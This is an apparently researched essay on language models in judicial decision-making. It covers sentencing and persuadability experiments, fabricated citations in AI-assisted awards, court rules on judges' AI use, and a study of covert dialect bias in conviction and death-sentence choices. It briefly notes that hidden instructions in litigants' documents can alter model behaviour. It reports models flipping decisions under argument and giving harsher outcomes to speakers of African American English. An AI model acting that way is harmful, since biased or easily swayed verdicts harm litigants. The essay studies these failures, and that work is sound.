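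Some influences on judges are hard to defend. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, describes an experiment in which the roll of rigged dice affected the sentences people chose. Liu also cites a study of Israeli parole boards, which granted about 65% of requests just after a food break and almost none just before the next one. Critics have replied that the boards didn't hear cases in random order, so hunger may not explain the drop.

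Courts sometimes decide similar cases differently, so the fact that a model does too isn't a decisive objection to using one, though none of this shows that a model would do better.

### Volokh's test

Without a list of correct judgments, it's hard to say how good a model must be before a court could use it. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a test in which software and human judges write opinions on the same cases, and evaluators decide which are more persuasive. If the software regularly wins and is secure against hacking, Volokh thinks we should in principle accept it as a judge, whether or not anything like human judgment produced its opinions.

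This test can be used even when there is no agreed correct decision to check against. We already assess human judges by whether their opinions persuade us, because we can't observe their thinking directly either. The test also requires a model only to match real judges, rather than perfect ones.

But an opinion can be persuasive because it leaves out evidence. If a model ignores the chat messages that prove a restaurant had closed, its opinion may look excellent to evaluators who never saw the messages. The organisers could give evaluators the whole record. This would make the test slow and expensive, but they would only need to run it once for each version of the software.

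The evaluators may also disagree with each other. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) asked two law graduates which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. They were comparing advocates' arguments, not judgments, and a larger panel of experienced judges might agree more often. Still, a contest with only a few evaluators could mostly measure their personal preferences.

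Taste matters most in cases where people disagree about values. *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) carries an abstract describing cases that Eric Alston and William Lehr think computation can't settle. Some involve facts that the law never anticipated. In others the facts are clear, but the legal standard doesn't determine whether they meet it, or the judge must weigh things that have no common scale. An opinion in such a case will persuade people who share the values behind it, so whoever picks the panel has a lot of influence over which software passes.

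In 2019, a model passing Volokh's writing contest probably seemed a long way off. Posner now says that models write polished opinions that can be hard to tell from human ones, but he still doesn't want them to replace judges, partly because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. Under Volokh's proposal, that wouldn't matter. The deeper disagreement is about accountability, which a writing contest can't settle.

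### Sentencing against 123 retired judges

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (*Justice Quarterly*, 2026), a study from the University of Haifa, compared sentences from 123 retired judges with those from GPT, Gemini and Claude in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The researchers prompted the models in three ways: with a bare request, with worked examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step.

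The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did, and every model deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, but they treat the judges' average as a minimal standard. They argue that a model that comes closer to this average than the judges do is also closer to any plausible correct answer. They conclude that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

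A small example shows when that follows. Three judges give 12, 24 and 36 months, so their average is 24. The model gives 26. It is two months from the average, whereas the judges are eight months from it on average (12, 0 and 12). Whether the model is more accurate depends on the correct sentence:

| Correct sentence (months) | Judges' average error | Error of a 24-month sentence | Error of the model's 26 months |
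|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 18 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| 40 | 16 | 16 | 14 |

Whatever the correct sentence is, a sentence exactly at the judges' average is never further from it than the judges' own sentences are on average. When the correct sentence lies between the harshest and most lenient sentences, some judges are too harsh and others too lenient, so averaging cancels part of the error.

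But if 10 months is correct, all three judges are too harsh, so their errors don't cancel out. Their average is then exactly as far off as the judges typically are, and the model is slightly further off. If 40 months is correct, the model does better than the judges, but only because it happened to be harsher than their average. The sentences alone don't show which row of the table applies. A model that learned about sentencing from past court decisions could easily share the judges' error, and it would then be close to their average because it was wrong in the same way.

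The comparison of consistency has a different problem, which is that it sets the spread among 123 different judges against repeated answers from one program, Claude. A fairer comparison would also measure how much different models disagree. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) gave various models identical cases in which breaking a contract and paying compensation would be cheaper than keeping it. One model recommended breaking the contract 3.9% of the time and another 100%. Telling models to act as an attorney shifted their advice in opposite directions depending on the model family. The study tested advice rather than sentencing, but a court that uses one very consistent model may be consistently getting answers that other models would dispute.

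For some legal questions, a better test is how closely a model's answers match the average person's. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, and the answer depends at least partly on what ordinary people think. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that Duke University researchers compared chatbots with people on such questions, and that the chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends.

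### Posner and Saran's experiments with federal judges

In Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent and disregarded sympathy for the defendant, while federal judges did the opposite. The experiment used an appeal, based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, that other researchers had earlier tested on 31 judges. It has four versions, in which the defendant is either sympathetic or not and the lower court either followed precedent or departed from it. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call it "a formalist judge", meaning one who applies the rules and disregards everything else.

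Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so the experiment gives a rough picture of how judges behave. Posner and Saran have since run another comparison, *Silicon Formalism*, on a more technical question. The participant plays a judge in one state and must decide which of two other states' laws governs a car accident. The judge's home state has either a firm rule for choosing or a flexible standard, depending on the version.

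Human judges decided this question inconsistently and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no errors under either the rule or the standard.

The models clearly did better on questions like this one, but the result has limits. An "error" here means a departure from the law, and Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows. Judges usually have clerks to research technical points, but those in the experiment did not. The original experiment was public before the newer models came out, so it may have been in their training data.

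Posner is not persuaded by his own models' good results. He thinks judges respond to experience and circumstances that their written opinions leave out, and that a model trained on opinions learns only the official reasons for a decision. He told his audience that he wants a human to "flip the coin" in a close case.

The war-crimes result also supports the opposite reading. If sympathy ought to affect an appeal, a legislature can write it into the law, where everyone can see and rely on it. When judges respond to sympathy without saying so, they disadvantage defendants they happen not to like.

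### Human errors in models

Models that ignore sympathy can still be swayed by other irrelevant factors. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested whether the order of the evidence affects a verdict. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases from an earlier experiment on people, and varied whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first. In some versions, the model also had to give a provisional view on guilt before its final one.

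The order of the evidence clearly affected GPT-4o, as it affects people. Asking for a provisional view also changed its final answers, though not in the way it changed people's. The newer GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects. Prompts designed to remove the effects helped only a little, and not reliably.

Liu tested five models on details about victims, defendants and witnesses, and compared the results with earlier findings about people:

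| Detail that changed | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad | Her moral character seems 0.5 points better on a 9-point scale | 0.5 to 1.9 points better |
| The employer in a discrimination case is prestigious | Damages are 3 times as high | About 1.6 to 3 times as high |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | The sentence is 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
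| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | A death sentence seems 1.5 points likelier on a 10-point scale | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

The models did as badly as people or worse on the victim effect. They did better than people on the witness's university, and four of the five did better on the prestigious company. On the embezzler's job, three models showed a smaller difference than people, DeepSeek V3.1 showed a larger one, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answer.

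These comparisons are rough because Liu ran each prompt only about ten times, used one story for each effect, and took the human figures from studies that used different stories. Some of the details may also be relevant. For example, a doctor who steals from patients may have abused their trust more seriously than a receptionist who does the same.

Liu also reports that the models, unlike people, didn't give a sexual-assault victim a lower rating for having first consented to some intimacy. But the two models that answered both versions gave the victim 9 out of 9 each time, so a victim who hadn't first consented to any intimacy couldn't have been rated higher.

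The models' awards also varied widely between runs. In the discrimination case, ChatGPT 5 Thinking awarded anywhere from $8 million to $35 million, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from $20 million to $325 million. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are naturally consistent. The Haifa models were more consistent than judges on two sentencing problems, but that may not carry over to damages, which have no obvious limits.

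### How easily a good advocate can sway a model

In Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* (2026), legal scholar Oisin Suttle says that AI models in legal settings "can be very persuadable". His comment is based on an experiment in which he and Lillis used 20 model set-ups as judges in 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, which suggests that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer.

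Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote arguments for each side. The model acting as judge then read the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, and picked a winner. Suttle and Lillis assigned advocates to sides at random, so if the quality of the argument made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. For two advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* contests, they measured persuadability as

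$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

This is zero if the two win equally often and 0.25 if one of them wins 75% of the time.

Every model could be persuaded to some degree. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, its win rate ranged from 63% to over 90%.

A judge should be somewhat persuadable, because there would be no point in hearing arguments that couldn't change the result, but it should respond to better legal arguments rather than better prose. Suttle and Lillis had an advocate model argue against a copy of itself that had also seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin, so legal content made some difference. However, GPT-4o was consistently the least persuasive advocate to the judge models,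 while neither of the two law graduates ranked it last.

A low score isn't necessarily good either. GPT-5-nano, with its reasoning set to the minimum, was the least persuadable judge, apparently because it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, the model changed 58% of its decisions. The most stable judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed 11%.

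A conversation can make the problem worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, first decided cases without any arguments and then read an argument for the other side. It changed its decision in 11% of cases when the prompt left out its earlier answer, and in 55% when the prompt included it. A judge who argues with a chatbot about a draft is in the second situation, and may take the chatbot's change of answer as a sign that the judge was right.

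No human judges took part, so the experiment can't show whether models are easier to persuade than people. Good lawyers presumably sway human judges too, but court records are poor evidence of how much, because good lawyers can choose strong cases. Researchers could compare the two by giving human judges the same 15 appeals and arguments.

The result weakens the argument from access. If a cheap AI judge favours whoever has the better lawyer or software, the tenant gets a hearing but may lose because the landlord used a more expensive model.

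### What consistency is worth

Researchers can measure how much sentences vary without knowing the correct sentence, but they can't measure how far the average is from it. Both contribute to error. If *t* is the correct sentence, then

$$\text{average squared error} = (\text{average sentence} - t)^2 + \text{variance}$$

The variance for the judges who gave 12, 24 and 36 months is 96. If their average sentence is correct, a model that always gave the same sentence could be wrong by up to 9.8 months (the square root of 96) and still do no worse than them on this measure. This margin is substantial, and it grows as judges disagree more. In a court where sentences depend heavily on which judge hears the case, consistency is worth having even if the model is somewhat inaccurate.

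The same calculation doesn't show whether sentences are too long overall, which matters to defendants. Suppose 300 people come before those three judges, 100 to each, and the correct sentence is 24 months. A hundred people get a year too little and a hundred get a year too much, so the total time in prison is right. A model that gave everyone 33 months would score better than the judges but add 225 years of undeserved imprisonment.

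Testing a model's consistency also takes more than repeating the same question. With no arguments to read, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, but swapping the order of the parties changed its decision in 18% of cases.

Consistency is most useful where the law supplies an answer, as in the car-accident problem, because somebody can check that the model is consistently right. It is less useful in appeals that divide judges. Their disagreement shows lawyers that the legal question is open, and a higher court or a legislature can settle it. A model that favours landlords 51 to 49 and always picks the likelier side would decide every case on that question for the landlord, so the question would look settled to outsiders.

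## What courts do with language models and what the rules allow

Judges already use language models for research and drafting, and some courts have built systems for this work. The evidence that a model has ever decided a case is much weaker, consisting mainly of unproven allegations and of judgments that cite cases nobody can find.

### Drafts, advice and alleged decisions

Some judges disclose that they have used a language model. In March 2023, Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court in India asked ChatGPT a general question about the law on bail when an attacker has acted with cruelty, and quoted the answer in an order refusing bail. He wrote in the order that the answer was included to give a broader picture of the law and expressed no view on the merits. By his account, it didn't affect the result.

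China's courts use language models in their ordinary work. In June 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced a language-model system that helps judges review files, prepare hearings and draft judgments. The Supreme People's Court, the country's highest, released a legal language model called Faxin that November. The existence of these systems doesn't show how closely judges check the drafts.

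Other uses come to light only when something goes wrong. Two American federal judges, for example, had to withdraw orders that an intern and a clerk had prepared with AI. In Quebec, an arbitrator dismissed a claim against a public health body in August 2025. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the award cited three court cases, an academic article and an earlier award, none of which existed. The award also cited a real labour decision that didn't support the point it was cited for.

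In 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award that cited invented cases. The court found that these cases were central to the reasoning and that the arbitrator had in effect delegated writing the reasons (Ziegler and Cyr, 2026, *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities*). It inferred the use of AI from the fake citations, but using AI was not itself the ground for annulment, according to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*. An award prepared with a model's help might have stood if the arbitrator had checked the citations.

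In the second Quebec case, *La Presse* reported in March 2026 that a Superior Court judgment for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case cited decisions that didn't exist. The defendants are appealing and allege that the judgment relies on fake Supreme Court of Canada cases. National's *Where's the source for this?* notes that nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI. Some commentators assume so anyway, and *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) states as fact that AI wrote the judgment.

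An invented case in a judgment is good evidence that nobody looked up the citation, but weaker evidence about who wrote the judgment, because the judge might have copied the citation from a lawyer's written argument. Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 249 fictitious citations between January 2024 and mid-April 2026, according to National, so judges come across them regularly. David Masuhara, a judge in British Columbia, now asks the parties for the full text of the decisions they cite, because a fake case usually has a name and a citation but no text.

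### Quebec's guidelines for judges

On 4 September 2026, Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts announced joint guidelines on judges' use of generative AI. In the press release, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the four chief judges say that generative AI cannot do the work of judging, even in part. The *La Presse* report helped create a sense of urgency, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), though the Superior Court had already published an *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025) six months before that report.

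Under the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, a judge should not use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome or drafting the reasons. The courts call these guidelines recommendations, although some of the wording is absolute. For instance, a judge "must not" use AI if the purpose or effect is to decide the outcome or interpret disputed facts.

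Judges may consider using AI for a few supporting tasks, such as translating text they have written, ordering events they have already identified, finding information in a particular document or summarising testimony. A summary may report what a witness said and in what order, but the judge alone decides what is relevant or credible. The courts call reporting testimony in this way descriptive selection, and deciding its relevance or credibility normative selection.

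This distinction is hard to apply, because any summary shorter than the testimony leaves something out. Suppose a witness says that the thief wore a red coat, that it was getting dark and that she had left her glasses at home. A summary that omits the glasses contains no opinion about her credibility, but it removes the judge's best reason to doubt her. The guidelines therefore require the judge to check the summary against the notes, recording or transcript. That should catch the omission, but it takes up much of the time the summary saved.

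In practice the permitted uses are narrower than the list suggests. Judges should not give a tool draft judgments, notes on a pending case or confidential information, and according to an appendix, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories. Judges may use AI to polish their own writing, but not draft judgments, a limit that press reports omit. They also should not submit recordings until the courts have evaluated a transcription tool. The courts warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions that change how a model behaves.

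Judges can use an optional checklist to check whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. The guidelines don't require them to tell the parties that they used AI. Lee points out that a losing party may be able to detect its use only by finding a faulty citation.

### The American immunity ruling

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant in a Nevada family case sued the state judge in federal court, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to rule on his motions, which goes further than anything established in Quebec. American judges have absolute immunity from civil lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. The litigant argued that this immunity didn't apply, because a ruling made without human thought wasn't a judicial act and a judge who delegated everything had acted without jurisdiction.

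On 12 August 2026, federal judge Gloria Navarro rejected both arguments and dismissed the case. Eugene Volokh, who proposed the persuasion test for AI judges, quotes the ruling at length in Reason. To decide whether an act is judicial, a court considers four things:

1. whether the act is a normal judicial function
2. whether the events took place in the judge's chambers
3. whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge
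4. whether the events arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity

Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and this one concerned the litigant's own case. He hadn't alleged that anything happened outside chambers, and he cited no authority for the claim that the judge lacked all jurisdiction.

The test therefore concerns the kind of act the judge performed, not how she reached the result. Navarro didn't need to decide at this stage whether the allegation was true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the judge used AI. It also doesn't hold that judges may delegate decisions to a model or that such decisions are valid. Volokh explains that a litigant can still raise the objection in a state court appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. The ruling only bars a federal lawsuit against the judge, and other courts may disagree with it.

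One reason to prefer human judges is that an identifiable person answers for the decision. In the United States, this means that a higher court can reverse the judge or a disciplinary body can act, though judges rarely have to pay compensation. Both reversal and discipline depend on somebody finding out how the judge made the decision.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Quebec's guidelines address judges who use a tool, while the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates the tool and its provider. An annex to the Act lists high-risk systems, including those meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. A provider may sell such a system only if it meets requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

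In May 2026 the European Commission published for consultation its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which interpret these rules in detail. Under these guidelines, a system that drafts judgments is high-risk, even if it only handles small claims. So is one that reads the facts of a case and suggests precedents that fit them. A search engine that finds precedents by keyword is not, because the judge still has to work out which ones matter.

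Purely administrative tools also fall outside the category. The Commission's examples include software that transcribes hearings, removes names from judgments or assigns cases by workload. A transcription error could harm someone, but the Commission reasons that the software does not assess the case. If the same software also picked out the key arguments from the transcript, it could fall within the category.

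Providers can claim an exemption for another group of tools, which help with judicial work only in minor ways. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks and improvements to work a person has already finished, such as correcting the style of a judgment. A program that compares a judge's draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft hasn't addressed can also qualify, provided it doesn't suggest the answers. A provider loses the exemption if the system profiles people, and can't gain it by splitting one product into parts that look harmless. For example, software that groups similar claims might be exempt by itself, but not as one stage of a system that then proposes text for the decision.

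A high-risk system stays high-risk even if a human reviews its output. The Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties that follow from the classification, so a company can't avoid those duties by promising that a judge will sign every draft. This rule is sensible because it is uncertain whether such review works.

The EU AI Act's preamble states that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Preambles to EU laws guide interpretation but don't create duties. Classifying a system as high-risk doesn't ban it. The binding articles require providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them, but don't specify how much of the file a judge must read before accepting a draft.

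Two kinds of use largely escape the rules on courts. One is use by the parties' lawyers, because they don't act on behalf of the court. A lawyer's program for forecasting a case is therefore not high-risk on this ground. (Arbitration gets no such exception. A system that helps an arbitrator decide is high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.)

The other is a judge's use of an ordinary chatbot. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intended, and a company that sells a general assistant may not intend it for judges. But under the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This rule would probably cover a court that set up a general model to draft its judgments, but it is less clear that it would cover one judge who pastes a file into a chatbot.

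The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including courts. The legislators blamed delays to the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

Systems already in service on that date have longer to comply. If a court installs a drafting system in November 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design, the provider and the court have until 2 August 2030, the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. If the court installs the system in January 2028 instead, it must comply from the start. This gives vendors a reason to sell early, and some European litigants could face an AI-assisted judge for years before the protections apply.

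### India and China

The High Court of the Indian state of Kerala adopted an AI policy in July 2025 for the district courts it supervises. Judges and staff may not use AI to reach findings, grant relief or produce an order or judgment. They may use only approved tools, and a translator or judge must check any machine translation. The policy has stronger enforcement provisions than Quebec's. Courts must keep a record of every use of AI, and anyone who breaks the rules can face disciplinary action. If people fill in the record honestly, courts can also use it to discover problems before a fake citation appears.

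China's rules permit much more. In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court issued opinions that encourage courts to develop AI to help with evidence, similar cases and drafting judgments, all of which Quebec's judges are supposed to handle themselves. AI still may not replace a judge's decision, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its output only as a reference, they remain responsible for the judgment, and they can decline to use the tools.

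Courts that agree only a human may judge a case can still disagree about whether a machine may write the first draft of the decision. A Chinese judge can receive a complete draft and comply with the rule by deciding whether to adopt it. Judges in Kerala and Quebec may not request such a draft.

### What France actually restricts

Article 33 of France's justice reform of March 2019 prohibits reusing the identity data of judges and court registry staff with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices. People often describe it as a ban on legal analytics, or even on predicting court decisions, but it is narrower than that. A violation can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

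The article leaves people free to predict how a type of case will end, or to compare one court's results with another's, such as the rates of shared custody in Pau and Montpellier. Researchers can also ask a model to sentence an invented defendant, since this doesn't involve a real judge's identity. The same reform provides for the publication of judgments, and courts remove a judge's name only when publishing it would endanger someone's safety or privacy.

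The restriction does cover forecasts built around a particular judge. Lera and colleagues' system for American cases used the judge's track record, and a French version that did this with named judges would probably be illegal. Because the article covers effects as well as purposes, comparing courts might also be illegal if one court had a single judge whom readers could easily identify.

France's Constitutional Council upheld the article in 2019, accepting that profiling could expose judges to pressure and encourage litigants to seek out favourable courts. But the article also makes it harder to find out whether a particular judge treats one group more harshly, which would be useful to know when comparing a model with the humans it might assist. The article does not address whether a judge may use a model.

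### Where the rules differ, and whether they require bias tests

Quebec's guidelines and the Commission's draft disagree most about small tasks:

| Task | Quebec's guidelines | The Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the style of a draft judgment | Outside the permitted uses | Exempt from the high-risk rules |
| Putting events in order | Possible for events the judge has identified | Not high-risk, even if the system finds the events in the evidence |
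| Summarising testimony | Possible if purely descriptive | Can be high-risk if the summary selects key arguments |
| Suggesting precedents that fit the facts | Outside the permitted uses | High-risk |
| Drafting the reasons | The judge must not use AI | High-risk |

The Commission and Quebec's courts are concerned about different risks when judges use AI to correct style. The Commission considers whether a tool could influence the decision, and correcting commas has little effect on it. Quebec's judges have no secure tool, so sending a draft to an outside company could reveal a judgment before the parties receive it. A secure system would remove that reason for the restriction, but the courts would still object to AI-written reasons.

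None of these rules clearly requires anyone to run counterfactual pairs through a model before a court uses it. In Quebec, judges should be able to recognise the risk of bias, and the courts want any tool for judicial work to be rigorously evaluated, but they don't specify a test. Knowing about the risk in general won't help a judge much, because a single draft can't reveal bias.

China's opinions require that AI in the courts be free of discrimination and open to testing and review, but they set no method and no threshold for acceptable differences between groups. Kerala's record of uses could show how often judges consult a model, but not whether the model is biased.

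The EU comes closest to requiring tests for bias. *Article 10 data and data governance* requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to detect, prevent and reduce them. Other parts of the AI Act require testing against metrics set in advance, and technical documentation that covers potentially discriminatory impacts. A provider could hardly meet these requirements without some testing for bias, but the Act doesn't say which groups to compare or how many cases to use.

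A provider that examines only the training data can also miss bias in the model's decisions. It could train a model on cases with equal numbers of male and female thieves and still find that the model sentences men more harshly, because the judges in those cases did. Testing the model on counterfactual pairs, which are cases identical except for the defendant's sex, would reveal this.

The July amendment allows more kinds of organisations, including those that use high-risk systems, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A court could therefore check whether its own system produced different results for different groups of real litigants. A test with invented defendants doesn't need this permission, because the researcher makes up their ethnicity.

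## Testing verdicts with the defendant's dialect

Developers train models not to say openly racist things, so a model might treat two defendants alike when the prompt names their race but differently when only their speech suggests it. Hofmann and colleagues tested for this by changing the dialect of an invented defendant's statement without mentioning race. Their paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Nature* in August and gives the same conviction and death-sentence rates as their March preprint.

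The researchers compared African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, with Standardized American English (SAE). AAE has its own grammar. In "she be drinking", for example, "be" marks a habit, so the sentence means that she usually drinks.

### One message in two guises

The method adapts the matched guise test, which psychologists and linguists have used on people since 1960. As Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues describe it in *Aligning to What?* (2025), a listener hears the same passage in two accents, or "guises", and answers questions about each speaker. Because the content is identical, a difference in the answers should reflect the listener's attitude to the group that the accent suggests. In the most controlled version, one person records both guises, so a more pleasant voice can't explain the result.

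People do judge speakers of African American English (AAE) differently. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners thought a Black speaker more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the speaker's alibi was in AAE.

For language models, the researchers replaced the recordings with tweets and called the method matched guise probing. One set of texts had 2,019 AAE tweets, each with an SAE translation. A typical tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation starts "I am so happy". The other set had 2,000 AAE and SAE tweets that weren't translations of each other.

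The translated pairs isolate dialect better, because with unrelated tweets a model might be reacting to what people write about rather than how they write. But two real defendants who speak different dialects would also say different things, so the unrelated tweets are closer to real use.

Some of the translations from African American English (AAE) into Standard American English (SAE) are flawed. "I'm finna go to sleep" means that the writer is about to go to sleep, but the translator wrote "finally going". In another pair, the AAE tweet contains the N-word and the SAE version has "guy", so a model could be reacting to that word rather than to the dialect.

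### From a tweet to a verdict

In the conviction experiment, the prompt introduced a man accused of a crime, quoted a tweet as his words, and ended with "He should be". The researchers recorded whichever word, "convicted" or "acquitted", had the higher probability after the baseline correction.

In the death-penalty experiment, the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder and ended with "He should be sentenced to". The options were "life" and "death". Both prompts also had versions with "she" and "they" in place of "he".

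The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, and the models got no other evidence. The researchers, who oppose using models for such decisions, wanted to test the effect of dialect alone. They chose convictions and death sentences because racial disparities there are well documented. African Americans are about 12% of adults in the United States but 33% of prisoners and more than 41% of people on death row.

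The researchers didn't ask the models to write out verdicts with reasons, partly because one model, RoBERTa, fills in missing words and isn't suited to writing text. Some others would have needed a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safety training), which can have unpredictable effects. The researchers also note that the reasons models write often don't match what they do.

### Convictions and death sentences

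The experiment covered twelve versions of five models, released between 2019 and 2023:

| Model | Convictions, AAE | Convictions, SAE | Death sentences, AAE | Death sentences, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (four sizes) | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa (two sizes) | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 (four sizes) | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
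| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All decisions together | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

Overall, the conviction rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for AAE, a relative increase of about 11%. The death-sentence rate was 4.9 points higher, a relative increase of about 21%. The relative increase is larger for death sentences mainly because they were rarer. Relative figures also depend on which outcome you count. The same 6.6-point difference in convictions means that the models acquitted AAE speakers 17% less often.

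The overall conviction rates come almost entirely from GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Judging from the published test statistics, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each made only about 600 decisions per dialect, while the two older models made about 54,000 between them. If all four models counted equally, the conviction rates for the two dialects would be about 61% and 49%, a gap of 12 points instead of 6.6. The overall gap therefore understates the gap for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two most capable models in the experiment.

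T5 is missing from the conviction results because its vocabulary doesn't contain "convicted" or "acquitted" as single tokens. It was also the only one of the five models with no significant overall difference in death sentences, though the results varied by model size. The two largest versions of T5 chose death more often for AAE, the smallest showed no difference, and the second smallest chose death less often (11.1% against 16.5%).

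Individual versions produced other exceptions. The smaller RoBERTa also chose death less often for speakers of AAE, and the largest GPT-2 convicted speakers of both dialects at the same rate. In all, seven of the eight versions tested on convictions were significantly harsher on speakers of AAE, as were eight of the twelve tested on death sentences.

With translated pairs of tweets, the gap was 8.5 points for convictions and 3.0 for death sentences. With unrelated tweets, it was 2.7 points for convictions and 8.5 for death sentences. All four gaps are in the same direction, which supports the general finding. But 3.0 points is the better estimate of dialect's own effect on death sentences, because the overall 4.9 also includes the effects of what the tweets were about.

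### What models associate with a name and with a dialect

To see what might explain the verdicts, Hofmann and colleagues measured which adjectives the models associated with AAE. They took the adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which American students picked from a list the five words that best described each of several ethnic groups. Other researchers repeated the study in 2012. The models' prompts were similar to "A person who says [tweet] tends to be".

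For the translated pairs, the association between an adjective *x* and AAE is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x \mid \text{AAE tweet } i)}{P(x \mid \text{SAE tweet } i)}$$

where *n* is the number of pairs. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after an AAE tweet and 1% after its translation, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means that dialect made no difference on average. How common the word is doesn't matter, because it affects the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

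This measures covert bias, since the prompt never mentions race. To measure overt bias, the researchers replaced the tweets with explicit mentions of race ("The black person is" and "The white person is") and calculated the same score.

GPT-4's results on the two measures were nearly opposite. The five adjectives it associated most with Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The five it associated most with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". An auditor who tested only prompts that named a race would have thought GPT-4 was, if anything, biased in favour of Black people.

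Across the models, the covert associations were closest to what the Princeton students of 1933 had said about African Americans. The *Nature* abstract goes further, calling them "more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans ever experimentally recorded". But the two aren't directly comparable, because the students in the Princeton studies were asked about a group by name, while the models were given samples of its dialect. People may be more negative about a dialect than they are willing to be about a named group, and the Princeton studies can't rule that out.

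### Model size and human feedback

The hope was that larger models would be less prejudiced because they understand AAE better. To measure how strongly a model stereotypes, the researchers averaged *q* over the adjectives that the 1933 students had applied to African Americans and subtracted the average for the other adjectives. A positive number means that AAE evokes the old stereotype.

Larger models predicted AAE text better, but their covert stereotypes were generally stronger. In T5, covert stereotype strength rose from 0.005 in the smallest version to 0.113 in the largest, and in RoBERTa from 0.118 to 0.166. Overt stereotypes mostly weakened with size. The link between size and covert stereotypes is weaker than the researchers suggest, though. GPT-2's covert score barely changed, from 0.087 in the smallest version to 0.089 in the largest, which is 13 times the size. The only model in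 the very large category was GPT-3.5, which had also been trained with human feedback, so its high score of 0.187 can't be put down to size alone.

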